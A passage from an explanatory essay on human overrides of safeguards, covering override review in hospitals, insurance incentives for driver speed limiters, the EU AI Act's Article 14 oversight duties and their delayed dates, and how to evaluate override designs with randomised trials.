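Keeping a log achieves little if nobody acts on it, as with the allergy records that staff in Boston left uncorrected. Reviewers could start with the few people who make the most bad overrides, but they should also check why those people receive so many alerts.

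Reviewing overrides takes time and may lead people to override only when they can easily defend the decision. A doctor who expects criticism after every override may accept a bad recommendation because nobody will ask her about it. Reviewers therefore also need to look at some accepted recommendations.

Financial rewards mostly go to people who would have used the safeguard anyway. Suppose an insurer in the example pays £100 to everyone who leaves the safeguard on, and this persuades the fifteen moderately risky drivers to do so. The insurer pays £9,500 to 95 people to change the behaviour of 15, or about £633 for each driver persuaded, and the five riskiest drivers still refuse.

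Rewards may not attract many people. Day and colleagues mention an ISA trial that had great difficulty finding volunteers, even with a 30% discount on car insurance. Drivers who speed a lot might gain the most from a discount, since their premiums are probably higher, but they also give up the most by accepting a limiter. Fines and penalty points affect them more directly, if the police catch them.

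### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some form of override for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and the courts. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of 27 July 2026), the people who oversee such a system must be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely.

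The article also requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that people tend to rely on machines too much. Each requirement applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

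These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* delayed them, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of how they are used. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

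On a plain reading, Article 14 rules out a hard stop that no overseer can lift, but it allows most of the other measures. An employer could ask for a reason, keep a log, review decisions afterwards or let only trained staff override the system. The article does not require anyone to check whether overrides lead to better decisions. If a bail system like the one described earlier came under these rules, a court could comply fully even if most of its judges made worse decisions than the algorithm.

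### How to evaluate an override

Evaluators should count everyone who was given the safeguard, whether or not they use it. Suppose the safeguard in the example halves harm when it is on. The 100 drivers would then cause 100 units of harm instead of 140, a fall of 29%. Users would cause 0.5 units each and refusers 3, so comparing the two groups would make the safeguard appear to prevent 83% of harm.

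Assigning designs at random is the best way to get the right comparison. A carmaker could give some cars an override that lasts a minute and others one that lasts until the car slows down, then compare all the cars in one group with all the cars in the other. A hospital could do the same with groups of clinicians, as Strom and his colleagues did. If random assignment is impossible, the next best choice is to introduce the design gradually, in an order unrelated to risk.

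The evaluators should then report harm-weighted use next to the ordinary rate. They could estimate each driver's risk from a month of driving before the safeguard comes on. In hospitals, reviewers could weight each alert by the harm they would expect from ignoring it. The reviewers should not know whether the clinician overrode the alert, because that must not affect the weight.

Detecting a difference in crashes takes many drivers. Suppose a new design gets the fifteen moderately risky drivers to use the assistance again, reducing total harm from 100 units to 87.5. If 6% of drivers made an insurance claim each year under the old design and claims fell in proportion, 5.25% would under the new one. A trial would need about 15,000 drivers per design to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year. Large carmakers sell enough cars for such a trial, but a study the size of the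 British one could measure only speeds and overrides.

A trial should also look for harm that the safeguard causes. The Philadelphia researchers checked every month for patients who had missed treatment, which is how they found all four delays. If they had counted only the dangerous prescriptions that the hard stop prevented, the trial would have looked like a clear success.
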